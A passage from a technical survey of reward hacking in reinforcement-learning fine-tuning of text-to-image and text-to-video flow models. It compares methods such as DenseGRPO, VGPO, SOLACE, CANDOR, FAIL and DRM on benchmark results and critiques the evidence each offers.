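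These step rewards also showed that, with Flow-GRPO's usual noise strength, nearly every trajectory lost reward at one of the last steps, so the added noise made almost all the pictures worse. Deng and colleagues therefore adjust the noise at each step until gains and losses in reward are about equally common.

Their finding fits Wang and Yu's criticism that the standard SDE step leaves grain in pictures. When that grain affects the ranking, training rewards pictures for a property of the training sampler that users of the ODE sampler will never see. Some of the faster progress with Flow-CPS, Wang and Yu's corrected sampler, should therefore come from more accurate rewards. This doesn't establish whether Flow-CPS delays hacking, and *GRPO-Guard* counts it among the methods that improve efficiency without addressing over-optimisation.

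*DenseGRPO* assigns credit to individual denoising steps more accurately than Flow-GRPO, but this did not protect image quality. On SD3.5-M, with the same KL penalties as Flow-GRPO, it raised the PickScore reward from Flow-GRPO's 23.31 to 24.64, while DeQA, which rates image quality, fell from 4.22 to 4.06. On GenEval, the reward rose from 0.95 to 0.97 and DeQA fell from 4.01 to 3.83. Deng and colleagues acknowledge "slight reward hacking in parts of tasks". They also tested a variant of Flow-GRPO that divides the final reward among the steps according to how similar each latent is to the finished one. On both tasks, its reward and DeQA scores fell between those of the other two methods, which suggests that all three gain reward and lose image quality in a similar way, but to different degrees.

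In the PickScore run, however, ImageReward rose from 1.28 to 1.41 and Aesthetic from 5.92 to 6.35. Both probably reward some of the same qualities as PickScore, so the fall in DeQA still matters.

### Crediting a step for what follows

*Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (Shao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result with a related method, VGPO. After each step, VGPO takes one long ODE step to a rough finished picture and scores it. A step's value is the sum of the scores from that point on, with later scores counting for less. Steps with a higher value also get more weight in the update.

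Without a KL penalty, VGPO raised SD3.5-M's GenEval score to 0.97 and Flow-GRPO raised it to 0.95, but VGPO degraded image quality much less. Its DeQA score was 3.45, compared with 2.77 for Flow-GRPO, and its ImageReward score was 0.94, compared with 0.44. VGPO's DeQA score was still well below the base model's 4.07, so it reduced hacking but did not stop it.

Shao and colleagues also tested these step values separately from VGPO's absolute-reward term, which is meant to keep training from stalling. Both tests used text rendering, again without a KL penalty.

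| Method | Text accuracy | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Step values only | 0.94 | 5.10 | 3.86 | 0.73 | 21.98 |
| Absolute term only | 0.94 | 5.21 | 3.88 | 0.86 | 22.27 |
| Both | 0.95 | 5.33 | 3.98 | 0.90 | 22.17 |

Finer credit alone improves the reward and most of the outside scores, so it doesn't necessarily speed up hacking. The paper's explanation for the success of the absolute term is harder to accept. If every picture in a group has the same value, the term adds the same amount to every advantage, and its effects on the update cancel on average. When values differ, on average it multiplies the group's update by $1 + k\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the values and $k$ is a constant. This gives more weight to groups with widely spread values and partly offsets the division by the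 standard deviation, which might be why the term helps.

In *DenseGRPO*, rough previews made with a single ODE step gave worse results than plain Flow-GRPO, yet VGPO relies on them. This may be because DenseGRPO subtracts one preview's score from the next, which magnifies the errors of both, whereas VGPO adds up several scores, which averages out some of the errors.

### Reusing old pictures

GRPO normally discards each batch after training on it. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores the highest-scoring picture from each group and later adds some of these pictures to new groups for the same prompts. The method is off-policy, meaning it learns partly from the outputs of an earlier version of the model.

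Old pictures create a difficulty for the ratio. If the ratio compares the current model with the one that made the old picture, the two may differ so much that clipping discards the picture, and this happened to over 40% of the reused samples. Zhang and colleagues keep the ordinary ratio for clipping and multiply the loss for the whole trajectory by a separate correction,

$$\prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_{t-\Delta t}\mid x_t,c)}{\pi_{\text{off}}(x_{t-\Delta t}\mid x_t,c)} ,$$

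where $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the earlier model that produced the picture. The share of clipped samples then falls to 11.8%. They also found that the log-probability of old trajectories drops sharply in the last few steps, where the noise is very small. This is the same weakness that concentrates Flow-GRPO's clipping at the final step. Their solution is to keep only the early part of an old trajectory and let the current model regenerate the rest. Training became unstable without either measure.

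*OP-GRPO* stores high-scoring pictures and reuses them in later batches. This could worsen hacking, since a stored picture may have scored well by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Two rules limit the risk. The method keeps at most one picture per prompt, and it lowers a stored picture's reward over time so that newer pictures replace old ones more easily. On SD3.5-M, *OP-GRPO* needed on average 34.2% of Flow-GRPO's training steps to reach the same final reward.

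### More damage, or the same damage sooner?

A fair comparison of two methods measures picture quality at the same reward. Some published results come close to this. The rows below give Flow-GRPO's score first and the variant's second, all on SD3.5-M.

| Variant tested by | Training reward | Training score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best checkpoints | GenEval | 0.95, 0.96 | 4.00, 3.98 | 1.12, 1.13 |
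| Zhang and colleagues, best checkpoints | PickScore | 23.32, 23.64 | 4.18, 4.23 | 1.26, 1.31 |
| Shao and colleagues, with KL penalty | GenEval | 0.95, 0.96 | 4.01, 4.05 | 1.03, 1.09 |
| Shao and colleagues, no KL penalty | GenEval | 0.95, 0.97 | 2.77, 3.45 | 0.44, 0.94 |
| Deng and colleagues, with KL penalty | GenEval | 0.95, 0.97 | 4.01, 3.83 | 1.03, 1.02 |
| Deng and colleagues, with KL penalty | PickScore | 23.31, 24.64 | 4.22, 4.06 | 1.28, 1.41 |

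Speed alone does not cause hacking. Reusing old images reaches the same reward much sooner with almost the same quality, and VGPO reaches a slightly higher reward with better quality. Sun and colleagues prevented the fall in GenEval on FLUX.1-dev by reshaping advantages, and they also report that both training rewards, HPS-v2.1 and CLIP, grew faster than with DanceGRPO.

Comparing methods at the same training step can misleadingly make the faster one look more damaging. At step 1,020 of the GenEval runs, the faster method, *OP-GRPO*, had a lower ImageReward than Flow-GRPO (1.21 against 1.37) but a higher GenEval score (0.88 against 0.68). Flow-GRPO's ImageReward also fell, reaching 1.12 by its best checkpoint.

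Speed alone can indirectly increase hacking when the reward has a maximum. If a faster method gets close to that maximum in a third of the usual steps and the developer keeps the old training length, the remaining two thirds of training can keep changing the pictures without raising the reward much.

It is still unclear whether TempFlow-GRPO's weights and *DenseGRPO* do more damage at a given reward or only reach that reward sooner. With the weights, the gold score collapsed after fewer steps, but no gold scores at matched rewards have been published. *DenseGRPO*'s PickScore reward is 1.33 points higher than Flow-GRPO's, so its lower DeQA score may only reflect further optimization. Its DeQA score when its reward first passed 23.31 would settle the question. A score near 4.22 would mean that it only reached that reward sooner, and a score near 4.06 would mean that it does more damage at the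 same reward.

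## Can a better reward close the gap?

Penalties and clipping limit how far a flawed reward can move a model, but they don't fix the flaw, so developers have also tried changing the reward. Some add a check for faults that the usual rewards miss, some compute the reward from the generator's own predictions, and some compare its outputs with pictures from a stronger model. Most of these rewards improve on ordinary training, at least over the training lengths tested, but a generator can learn to exploit them too.

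### A reward for artefacts

Because the usual rewards rarely penalise doubled limbs or bent tennis rackets, Hong and colleagues built a reward for such faults alone. ArtifactReward shows each picture to a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, and asks whether it contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the probability of the answer "no", relative to "yes":

$$R_{\text{art}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}} .$$

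Hong and colleagues don't retrain the vision-language model. They improve the question instead, starting from "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" and using about 200 labelled examples:

1. Find the pictures that the current question leads the model to misjudge.
2. Have a language model explain the errors and rewrite the question.
3. Score each version by the probability it gives to the correct labels, keep the best few, and repeat.

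One resulting question lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic or surreal effects.

On the 202 pairs of clean and flawed pictures that most reward models failed, ArtifactReward scored the flawed picture higher in 39 pairs and the clean one higher in 161. ImageReward, the best of the existing models, did so in 133. The test set is about as large as the set used to optimise the question, and if the two overlap, ArtifactReward's result is inflated.

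Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to five training rewards on both sizes of Janus-Pro. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings on WISE for the larger size.

| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
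| HPS, Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Realism rises in all ten comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.19. Aesthetics falls in every run that includes HPS, as one would expect if ArtifactReward removes some of the gloss. ArtifactReward does little for prompt fidelity. Adding it to HPS recovers only about half of the consistency that training on HPS alone loses.

Hong and colleagues don't report an attempt to exploit ArtifactReward, but it has obvious weaknesses. A plain wall has no artefacts, so the reward alone would favour empty pictures. HPS counteracts this by favouring vivid scenes, but Grounding DINO already pushes the model towards simple ones. The instruction to ignore surreal effects could also allow malformed bodies to pass as a stylistic choice. The evaluation might not detect these exploits, since GPT-4o is also a vision-language model and judges much the same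 property.

These results also come from an autoregressive generator. ArtifactReward needs only a finished image, so it could also be used with FLUX.1-dev or SD3.5-M. But flow models develop other faults, such as grain, stripes and grid patterns, which a question tuned on bent rackets may not detect. Someone would have to notice a new fault first, but developers could then collect examples from the hacked model and optimise the question again. This would take little effort because so few examples are needed.

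### A generator that scores itself

A different proposal does away with the external reward model. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, use the generator's own ability to remove noise. Their method, SOLACE, works as follows:

1. Generate a group of 16 pictures for one prompt and keep their latents $x_0$.
2. Add the same eight noise samples $\epsilon$ to each latent, at several noise levels $t$. The samples come in opposite pairs, so they average to zero.
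3. Have the generator predict the noise. Since $x_0$ is known, its estimate is $\hat\epsilon = v_\theta(x_t,t,c) + x_0$.
4. Average the squared errors and convert them into a reward,

$$S = -\log\big(\text{MSE}(c) + \delta\big),$$

where $\text{MSE}(c)$ is the error when the model sees the prompt $c$, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant.

The idea is that pretraining taught the model what real pictures look like, so it should recover noise more accurately from good pictures. Kim and Cho support this by comparing sampling settings. Average confidence was 0.31 for pictures made in ten steps without classifier-free guidance. It rose to 0.52 when they added guidance and to 0.98 when they also used twenty steps, and the pictures improved in the same order.

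However, GRPO compares pictures made for the same prompt with the same settings. Lee and colleagues showed that, among such pictures, confidence is higher for simple ones, not correct ones. They also computed confidence without giving the model the prompt, and the result had a within-group correlation of 0.999 with the original. SOLACE's reward therefore carries almost no information about whether a picture matches its prompt.

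### What stops it from rewarding blank pictures?

Nothing in the reward prevents the generator from collapsing to a single image. If it produced the same grey rectangle every time, $x_0$ would be fixed in advance, so the generator could compute the noise exactly and earn the highest possible reward. Kim and Cho observed a collapse of this kind, in which training produced blank or textureless pictures.

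The method updates only the last 60% of the denoising steps and generates the candidate images with guidance. Training collapsed when either restriction was removed. Much of the layout is already in place by the later steps, which probably makes it harder for an update to empty the scene. The method also uses a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.04$.

These measures help keep the model from producing blank pictures, but they don't make blank pictures score badly. They don't always work. Lee and colleagues used them when training on this reward, and their model still drifted towards simple pictures.

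One could also compute confidence with a frozen copy of the base model, so that the generator can't raise its reward by changing the scorer. Kim and Cho tried this and saw no severe over-optimisation, but the gains were smaller. The text score reached 0.61 with the frozen copy, compared with 0.67 when the model being trained computed the confidence.

The two groups disagree about how much SOLACE helps. Kim and Cho report that it raised SD3.5-M's GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.71 and its text score from 0.61 to 0.67. When Lee and colleagues tested the public checkpoint, it scored 0.692 on GenEval against 0.687 for the base model, and both scored 0.626 on text. Much of the difference comes from the base model, which scored higher in Lee and colleagues' tests. In Kim and Cho's user study, however, 40 people gave about 3,600 responses and favoured SOLACE's pictures over the base model's for both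 realism and fidelity to the prompt, so the automatic benchmarks may not measure the improvements people noticed.

Kim and Cho also claim that SOLACE alleviates hacking caused by other rewards. They took models already trained with Flow-GRPO and trained them further on confidence alone. The clearest case is the model trained on PickScore:

| Measured by | Model | GenEval | Text | PickScore | ImageReward |
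|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Cho | trained on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 1.26 |
| Kim and Cho | then on SOLACE | 0.77 | 0.70 | 22.73 | 1.07 |
| Lee and colleagues | trained on PickScore | 0.75 | 0.73 | 23.47 | 1.31 |
| Lee and colleagues | then on SOLACE | 0.72 | 0.68 | 22.70 | 1.04 |

In Kim and Cho's measurements, SOLACE restores the PickScore model's ability to draw the right objects but loses about two thirds of the PickScore gain. In Lee and colleagues' measurements, the PickScore model had no problem on GenEval before SOLACE, and SOLACE lowers all four scores. The two groups may have started from different versions of the PickScore model, since their scores are much closer after SOLACE than before it. Until someone explains the difference in starting scores, the table is weak evidence that SOLACE repairs a hacked model.

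### Rewarding what the prompt explains

Lee and colleagues keep the noise-recovery test but use it to ask a different question: how much does the prompt help? Their reward, CANDOR, compares the error without the prompt to the error with it, on the same noisy latent:

$$D = \log \text{MSE}(\varnothing) - \log \text{MSE}(c).$$

Suppose a blank picture has an error of 0.10 with or without the prompt, while a detailed and faithful picture has an error of 0.40 without the prompt and 0.36 with it. SOLACE's reward is 2.30 for the blank picture and 1.02 for the detailed one. CANDOR's is 0 for the blank picture and 0.11 for the detailed one, because any difficulty that affects both errors equally cancels out. (In training, Lee and colleagues also standardise $D$ across the batch at each of five noise levels before averaging.)

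$D$ is a weak but real signal of correctness. On the base model's own pictures, the prompt lowers the error by only about 2% on average, but $D$ still ranks the more correct picture higher in 60% of same-prompt pairs on GenEval and 63% on text rendering. The correlation between $D$ and visual complexity is only about 0.1.

Lee and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on CANDOR alone for 2,000 iterations, using text-rendering prompts and a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.04$.

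| Model | GenEval | Text | CLIP | HPS-v2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.687 | 0.626 | 0.284 | 0.283 | 0.91 |
| CANDOR, iteration 1,040 | 0.715 | 0.701 | 0.288 | 0.294 | 1.07 |
| CANDOR, iteration 1,520 | 0.703 | 0.722 | 0.286 | 0.295 | 1.07 |
| CANDOR, iteration 2,000 | 0.706 | 0.704 | 0.285 | 0.297 | 1.09 |

Text rendering improves most, which may partly reflect the choice of training prompts. In the second half of the run, the preference scores rise while the GenEval and CLIP scores fall. These changes are small and come from a single run, but ruling out the start of reward hacking would require longer training.

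CANDOR could be exploited too. A generator could raise $D$ by getting worse at denoising without the prompt. Lee and colleagues tested the trained model on the base model's pictures and found that its error without the prompt had fallen slightly, so it had not done this. A generator could also exaggerate the prompt's influence, much as stronger guidance does. But guidance alone raised the base model's text score to at most 0.644 and reduced the preference scores at high settings, so it does not fully explain CANDOR's gains.

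A third possibility is that a picture makes its prompt too obvious. For example, it could have the words of the prompt written across the scene, and those words would be easy to predict from the prompt whatever the scene looked like. The published examples show no sign of this, but CANDOR's picture files are on average 11% to 12% larger than the base model's. Either extra detail or clutter could explain the difference.

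When Lee and colleagues used CANDOR to continue training the public Flow-GRPO models, the results were better than SOLACE's. The model trained on PickScore improved from 0.73 to 0.76 on text score and from 23.47 to 23.55 on PickScore, while losing only 0.01 on GenEval. The model trained on GenEval lost 0.02 on GenEval and gained 0.16 on ImageReward. However, both models were in fairly good condition to begin with. Lee and colleagues did not try CANDOR on a badly hacked model, or alongside a preference reward in a run that would otherwise lead to hacking.

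### Pictures to imitate

A frozen reward model is easy to exploit because it isn't updated on the pictures it wrongly scores highly. *FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a discriminator, a network that learns throughout training to distinguish the generator's pictures from expert ones. The expert pictures are 13,000 images from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one per prompt, and the generator is FLUX.1-dev.

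In the version closest to GRPO, FAIL-PG, the reward is

$$r(x) = -\log\big(1-\sigma(D_\omega(x))\big),$$

where $D_\omega(x)$ is the discriminator's score and $\sigma$ turns it into the estimated probability that the picture is an expert's. A perfectly trained discriminator would estimate this as $p_E/(p_E+p_\theta)$, where $p_E$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities that the expert and the generator produce the picture. Substituting it gives

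$$r(x) = \log\left(1+\frac{p_E(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right).$$

The reward for any kind of picture therefore falls as the generator overproduces it. Suppose that 10% of the expert's pictures have a glossy finish. If 10% of the generator's do too, the reward for a glossy picture is 0.69. If the generator's share rises to 90%, the reward is only 0.11 for a glossy picture and 2.30 for a natural one. In theory, this also discourages a loss of variety.

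FAIL-PG normalises this reward within groups and uses a KL penalty, but it estimates the importance ratio from flow-matching losses, so it doesn't need the SDE sampler. The other version, FAIL-PD, passes the discriminator's gradient directly into the generator. Both start with supervised training on the expert pictures and keep mixing them into each batch.

The paper's most useful control is a reward model trained on the same expert data and then frozen. The paper measures fidelity with UniGenBench and DPG-Bench, another long-prompt test, and samples all images without guidance.

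| Method | Steps | UniGenBench | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | – | 51.84 | 76.74 | 8.71 |
| Supervised training only | – | 58.22 | 80.34 | 9.28 |
| Frozen reward, direct gradient | 50 | 59.76 | 81.65 | 10.18 |
| Frozen reward, direct gradient | 400 | 57.97 | 80.35 | 8.90 |
| FAIL-PD | 400 | 62.17 | 84.14 | 10.82 |
| FAIL-PD | 800 | 63.38 | 84.55 | 11.17 |
| FAIL-PG | 400 | 64.75 | 84.59 | 11.41 |

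With the frozen reward, the model improves at first and then gets worse on all three measures while its training reward keeps rising. FAIL-PD, whose discriminator keeps learning, continues to improve. This is good evidence that updating the reward matters, although a frozen model trained on only 13,000 prompts is a weak baseline. Some of the training prompts also come from UniGenBench's training set, so the gain on DPG-Bench is more convincing than the gain on UniGenBench.

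Updating the reward did not prevent collapse in every version. FAIL-PG learned fastest but collapsed after step 450, while FAIL-PD was still improving at step 2,000. Ma and colleagues suggest that a single score per image doesn't constrain the model enough during long training runs. That explanation is plausible, and it would also apply to GRPO, which learns from the same kind of score.

### Combining the discriminator with HPSv3

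Ma and colleagues also tested FAIL as a safeguard for an ordinary preference reward. For the GRPO-like version, they normalised the discriminator and HPSv3 scores separately, then added them.

| Reward | Learning method | UniGenBench | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | direct gradient | 58.50 | 82.15 | 12.21 |
| HPSv3 and discriminator | direct gradient | 60.88 | 84.49 | 12.94 |
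| Discriminator | direct gradient | 62.17 | 84.14 | 10.82 |
| HPSv3 | normalised scores | 61.27 | 84.11 | 12.56 |
| HPSv3 and discriminator | normalised scores | 64.27 | 84.70 | 11.75 |
| Discriminator | normalised scores | 64.75 | 84.59 | 11.41 |

With direct gradients, the combination beats HPSv3 alone on every measure, including the HPSv3 score. With normalised scores, the combination has better fidelity than HPSv3 alone but loses about 70% of HPSv3's advantage on the HPSv3 score.

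Ma and colleagues describe the HPSv3 runs as reward hacking because their fidelity scores "degrade significantly". Those scores are lower than FAIL's but still higher than those of the untrained model and of supervised training. So the table shows that the discriminator improves fidelity, but not that fidelity was collapsing without it. The paper also concludes that the combination increases diversity, but its main results include no diversity score.

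Imitation is also limited because the model can at best copy the expert, including any look that Gemini gives its pictures. On a benchmark scored by HPSv3, FAIL-PD raised the overall score from 10.43 to 11.28 but lowered the score for science pictures from 11.24 to 9.59.

### When there is only one example per prompt

The theory behind FAIL compares whole distributions, but FAIL has only one expert picture for each prompt. This is a general difficulty for rewards that judge a set of outputs against real examples. If a generator takes only a class label, such as "goldfish", its outputs can be compared with hundreds of real photographs with that label, but a detailed text prompt may have only one matching picture. The discriminator then has to learn what expert pictures look like across prompts, and it can't learn how much the pictures for any one prompt should vary. Success with class labels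 would therefore be encouraging evidence about overall realism in text-to-image models, but much weaker evidence about variety across seeds.

One alternative is to reward variety without reference pictures. DiverseGRPO, as Liu, He and Li describe it, sorts a group's pictures into clusters with similar content and gives each a bonus,

$$R_i' = R_i + \frac{\lambda}{|C_i|},$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of pictures in the same cluster. If seven of eight pictures look alike, each of them gets $\lambda/7$ and the odd one out gets $\lambda$. The bonus directly opposes convergence on one look. But it rewards rarity of any kind, so a broken picture that resembles no other also gets the full bonus, and the main reward has to outweigh it.

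### Larger reward models and scores for unfinished pictures

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DRM* that a model that can generate good pictures should also be good at judging them. Their reward model starts from SD3.5-M with its last three layers removed, which leaves about 2 billion parameters. They trained it on 1.4 million pairs of pictures with human preferences, adding noise to both pictures in each pair so that it would learn to score unfinished ones.

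On the test set of HPDv3, the preference data behind HPSv3, DRM matches human preferences on 74.0% of clean pairs, compared with 66.3% for the 2-billion-parameter version of HPSv3 and 76.9% for the 7-billion-parameter version. DRM's accuracy is 73.0% at timestep 500 but drops to 65.1% at the noisier timestep 750. Pretraining greatly improves accuracy. At low resolution, the pretrained network reached 71.9% after one pass through the data, while the same network trained from random weights reached 63.0% after three.

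Scoring noisy latents makes a different form of GRPO possible. At each denoising step, Step-GRPO draws six candidates for the next latent, scores them and computes advantages among the six, so it can assign credit before the image is finished. All models in the table started from SD3.5-M.

| Reward and algorithm | ImageReward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.01 | 8.95 |
| PickScore, GRPO | 1.14 | 9.64 |
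| HPSv3, GRPO | 1.15 | 9.71 |
| DRM, GRPO | 1.14 | 10.07 |
| DRM, Step-GRPO | 1.17 | 10.28 |

The model trained on DRM scores higher on HPSv3 than the model trained on HPSv3 itself. So the HPSv3 run had probably not gone far enough to exploit its reward, and the comparison is weak evidence of which reward would resist hacking longer. The evaluation is also poorly suited to detecting hacking. It relies on PickScore, HPSv3 and ImageReward, and DRM learned from preference data associated with all three. It includes no test of prompt fidelity, such as GenEval. DRM and the generator also share their pretrained weights, so they may share blind spots.

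Zhang and colleagues also used DRM without training, by drawing six candidates at each of 50 steps and keeping the best. This raised HPSv3 to 9.49 and LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, from 0.650 to 0.662. Generation took 9.8 seconds instead of 2.9. Errors can still build up over the 50 choices within a picture, but they can't build up from one picture to the next because the weights don't change.

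### Does scaling prevent hacking or postpone it?

DRM's comparison with HPSv3 suggests that larger reward models predict preferences better, which is also the promise of work on scaling them, such as *RewardDance* (2025). Hong and colleagues group *RewardDance* with the models that compute a score from the probabilities of particular answer words, as ArtifactReward does. But a reward model that is accurate on an existing set of pictures may still make mistakes that a generator can find and exploit during training.

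In the earlier model of a biased reward, $R = q + \lambda f$, a more accurate reward might halve $\lambda$, the undeserved bonus for saturation. While pictures still differ in quality, the smaller bonus affects fewer rankings, so hacking starts later. But once the pictures in a group are equally good, dividing by the group's spread cancels $\lambda$, however small it is, so the better reward delays hacking in this example but does not prevent it.

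The outcome is different if the reward model has learned that too much saturation is bad. Its score might then be

$$R = q + \lambda f - \kappa f^2, \qquad \kappa > 0,$$

which is highest at $f = \lambda/(2\kappa)$. Training would stop increasing saturation at that point, and if the point lies within the range of natural pictures, the bias does little harm. A larger model could get there, but it would need examples of overdone pictures that people rejected. FAIL's discriminator collects such examples automatically, because each new exploit appears in its training data.

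The available comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward model's size. In Wang, Zang and colleagues' FLUX.1-dev runs, training on HPSv3 lowered GenEval scores, but by less than training on the older, CLIP-based HPSv2. The two rewards also differ in design and training data. Ma and colleagues tried three discriminators, one built on the vision network DINOv3, one on a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model and one on FLUX.1-dev itself. The choice made little difference for FAIL-PG. Its UniGenBench scores ranged from 63.33 to 64.75, and the largest network scored lowest.

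To tell whether a larger reward model prevents reward hacking or only delays it, a study would have to vary only the reward model's size and continue every run until quality fell or clearly stopped changing. A wide spread of reward scores late in training would not be enough evidence of prevention, because a reward model can give pictures very different scores and still rank them wrongly.

### How thoroughly each reward was tested

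The table covers the main results of each paper.

| Method | Generator | Long training | Human judges | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | Janus-Pro | No test of late exploitation | None | None |
| SOLACE | SD3.5-M | Collapses without its restrictions | 40 people, against the base model | In the supplement |
| CANDOR | SD3.5-M | 2,000 iterations, gains level off | None | None |
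| FAIL-PD | FLUX.1-dev | Still improving at step 2,000 | None | None |
| FAIL-PG | FLUX.1-dev | Collapses beyond step 450 | None | None |
| DRM with Step-GRPO | SD3.5-M | No test of late exploitation | None | Only for sampling without training |

FAIL-PD has the best record in a long training run, but Ma and colleagues tracked that run with UnifiedReward, which also rose while Wang and colleagues' pictures turned dark. SOLACE is the only method here with a human study, but that study compared it with an untrained model, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer a preference-trained model that SOLACE had supposedly repaired.

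## What is different about video?

Rewards are harder to get right for video than for pictures. The quality of a clip depends on its movement, how each frame looks and whether the whole matches the prompt, and these goals can conflict. Reward models usually score a clip from only a sample of its frames, and some judge movement badly. Clips also take far more computation to generate than pictures, so developers train on fewer of them.

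### Smaller clips and smaller groups

Xue and colleagues used 64 H800 GPUs to train HunyuanVideo, twice as many as for FLUX.1-dev and eight times as many as for Stable Diffusion v1.4. Developers save computation by training on smaller clips and generating fewer of them per prompt. *Seeing What Matters* (Ni, Liang et al., 2025) trained Wan2.1-T2V-14B on clips of 240 by 416 pixels in groups of eight, then doubled the resolution for evaluation. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) used groups of only four.

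In a group of four clips, the mean reward is typically half a standard deviation away from the prompt's average reward, compared with a fifth of one in Flow-GRPO's groups of 24. These errors slow learning, but they are random, so they largely cancel over many updates.

### What the HunyuanVideo gains measure

Xue and colleagues had trouble finding a usable reward for HunyuanVideo. VideoScore's scores were too unstable to optimise. VisionReward-Video rates 29 aspects of a clip, and its ratings made sense overall but were inaccurate on individual aspects. The team settled on VideoAlign's ratings for visual quality and motion quality, and left out its third rating, for match to the prompt, because it was also unstable. They also gave VideoAlign more frames per second, which made training steadier.

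Training raised the visual-quality rating from 4.51 to 7.03 and the motion-quality rating from 1.37 to 3.85. The paper reports gains of 56% and 181%, and the larger figure appears in its abstract. These percentages mean little, because VideoAlign's scale has no natural zero and some of its ratings are negative. If every motion rating were one point higher, the same improvement would be a 105% gain. More importantly, both ratings were the training reward, so they would also rise in a hacked run. The human evaluation is better evidence. Artists compared clips for 200 prompts and consistently preferred the trained model's.

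A higher motion score doesn't necessarily mean better movement, either. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested VideoReward, which comes from the same paper as VideoAlign, on videos from eight instruction-guided editing models. They made each clip choppier by holding every second or every fourth frame, or froze it on its first frame. VideoReward's motion-quality score ranked one of these versions above the original in 98% of cases, whereas people preferred the original to the choppy versions in 96% to 98% of votes. When they fine-tuned the editing model UniVideo on a composite reward that included consistency between frames, movement fell by 61%. The same reward increased movement by 19% on CogVideoX-2b, so the effect also depends on the generator. These experiments concern editing, and the fine-tuning passed the reward's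 gradient directly into the generator instead of using GRPO. But training on VideoAlign also made clips more static in the text-to-video GRPO run on Wan2.1-T2V-14B described earlier.

Ni and colleagues used their own version of DanceGRPO to train Wan2.1-T2V-14B on the same two VideoAlign ratings. They then evaluated the result on VBench, whose measures were not part of the reward.

| Wan2.1-T2V-14B | Visual quality (trained) | Motion quality (trained) | VBench, quality | VBench, prompt match | VBench, total |
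|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.62 | 0.59 | 83.36 | 71.20 | 80.92 |
| DanceGRPO | 3.09 | 0.86 | 83.63 | 69.68 | 80.84 |
| ViPO | 3.55 | 1.15 | 83.98 | 72.59 | 81.70 |

(The paper prints the labels of the two VBench components the other way round. VBench gives quality four times the weight of prompt match, and the totals only work out with the labels as above.)

DanceGRPO raised the motion rating by almost half, but the VBench total barely changed. Within that total, the score for prompt match, which the reward did not include, fell by 1.5 points. This is a milder form of what happened when FLUX.1-dev was trained on HPS alone.

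ViPO is Ni and colleagues' own method. Ordinary GRPO applies one advantage to the entire clip, while ViPO gives each position $p$ in the latent its own:

$$A_i^p = M(p)\,A_i .$$

The weight $M(p)$ comes from the vision network DINOv2 and is larger where the clip's main visual features are strongest. The method concentrates learning on those regions but doesn't change which clips the reward favours. It improved both the ratings used in training and VBench, perhaps because it disturbs the rest of the frame less.

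ViPO had a similar effect on FLUX.1-dev with HPS-v2.1 as the reward. DanceGRPO lowered ImageReward from 1.15 to 1.04, and ViPO raised it to 1.19. Both comparisons depend on how well Ni and colleagues tuned their DanceGRPO baseline.

### Why start every clip from the same noise?

Xue and colleagues report that separate starting noise "always leads to reward hacking phenomena" in video and makes training unstable, so they adopted shared starting noise. They illustrate the problem with a pair of HunyuanVideo results for one prompt, about water splashing in a clear glass, but don't test an explanation for it.

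One possible explanation is that training can exploit a flaw in the reward only where the outputs in a group differ. The starting noise determines much of a clip's composition, so clips that start from different noise may differ in layout, colour and camera distance, and a reward model may score some of these variations higher than others. Clips that start from the same noise differ less in these ways, which leaves training less opportunity to exploit such biases.

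VideoAlign does seem to have biases of this kind. In *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) sorted 2,000 real videos into 10 to 20 groups by subject and scored them all. They expected similar quality for every subject, but VideoAlign's scores had a standard deviation of up to 56% of the mean, compared with about 3% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general vision-language model. VideoAlign's biases were even stronger on generated videos.

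This evidence is indirect. A preference for one subject over another matters only to the extent that clips in the same group, which share a prompt but use different seeds, differ in content. Low variation also doesn't prove that a judge is better, since a model that gave every video the same score would have none.

Separate noise doesn't ruin every run. Flow-GRPO originally used it on SD3.5-M and, with a KL penalty, avoided most of the measurable damage, though on images and with different rewards. Shared noise also has a drawback, because the model can't learn from a group that one composition is better than another if composition hardly varies within it.

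### When a rating stops telling clips apart

Li, Liang and colleagues focus on what happens when several ratings are added up. As training proceeds, the clips for a prompt may all score about the same on one rating, which they call saturation. Small errors then determine the clips' order on that rating, and with fixed weights these errors keep influencing every update. In their curves for Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, the VideoAlign reward under DanceGRPO repeatedly collapsed and recovered late in training. Using Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge delayed saturation but didn't prevent it.

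Their method, TaRoS, recalculates the weights of the ratings for every group:

1. Arrange the $K$ ratings in order, beginning with visual quality, because people can't judge movement well in a clip with badly degraded frames.
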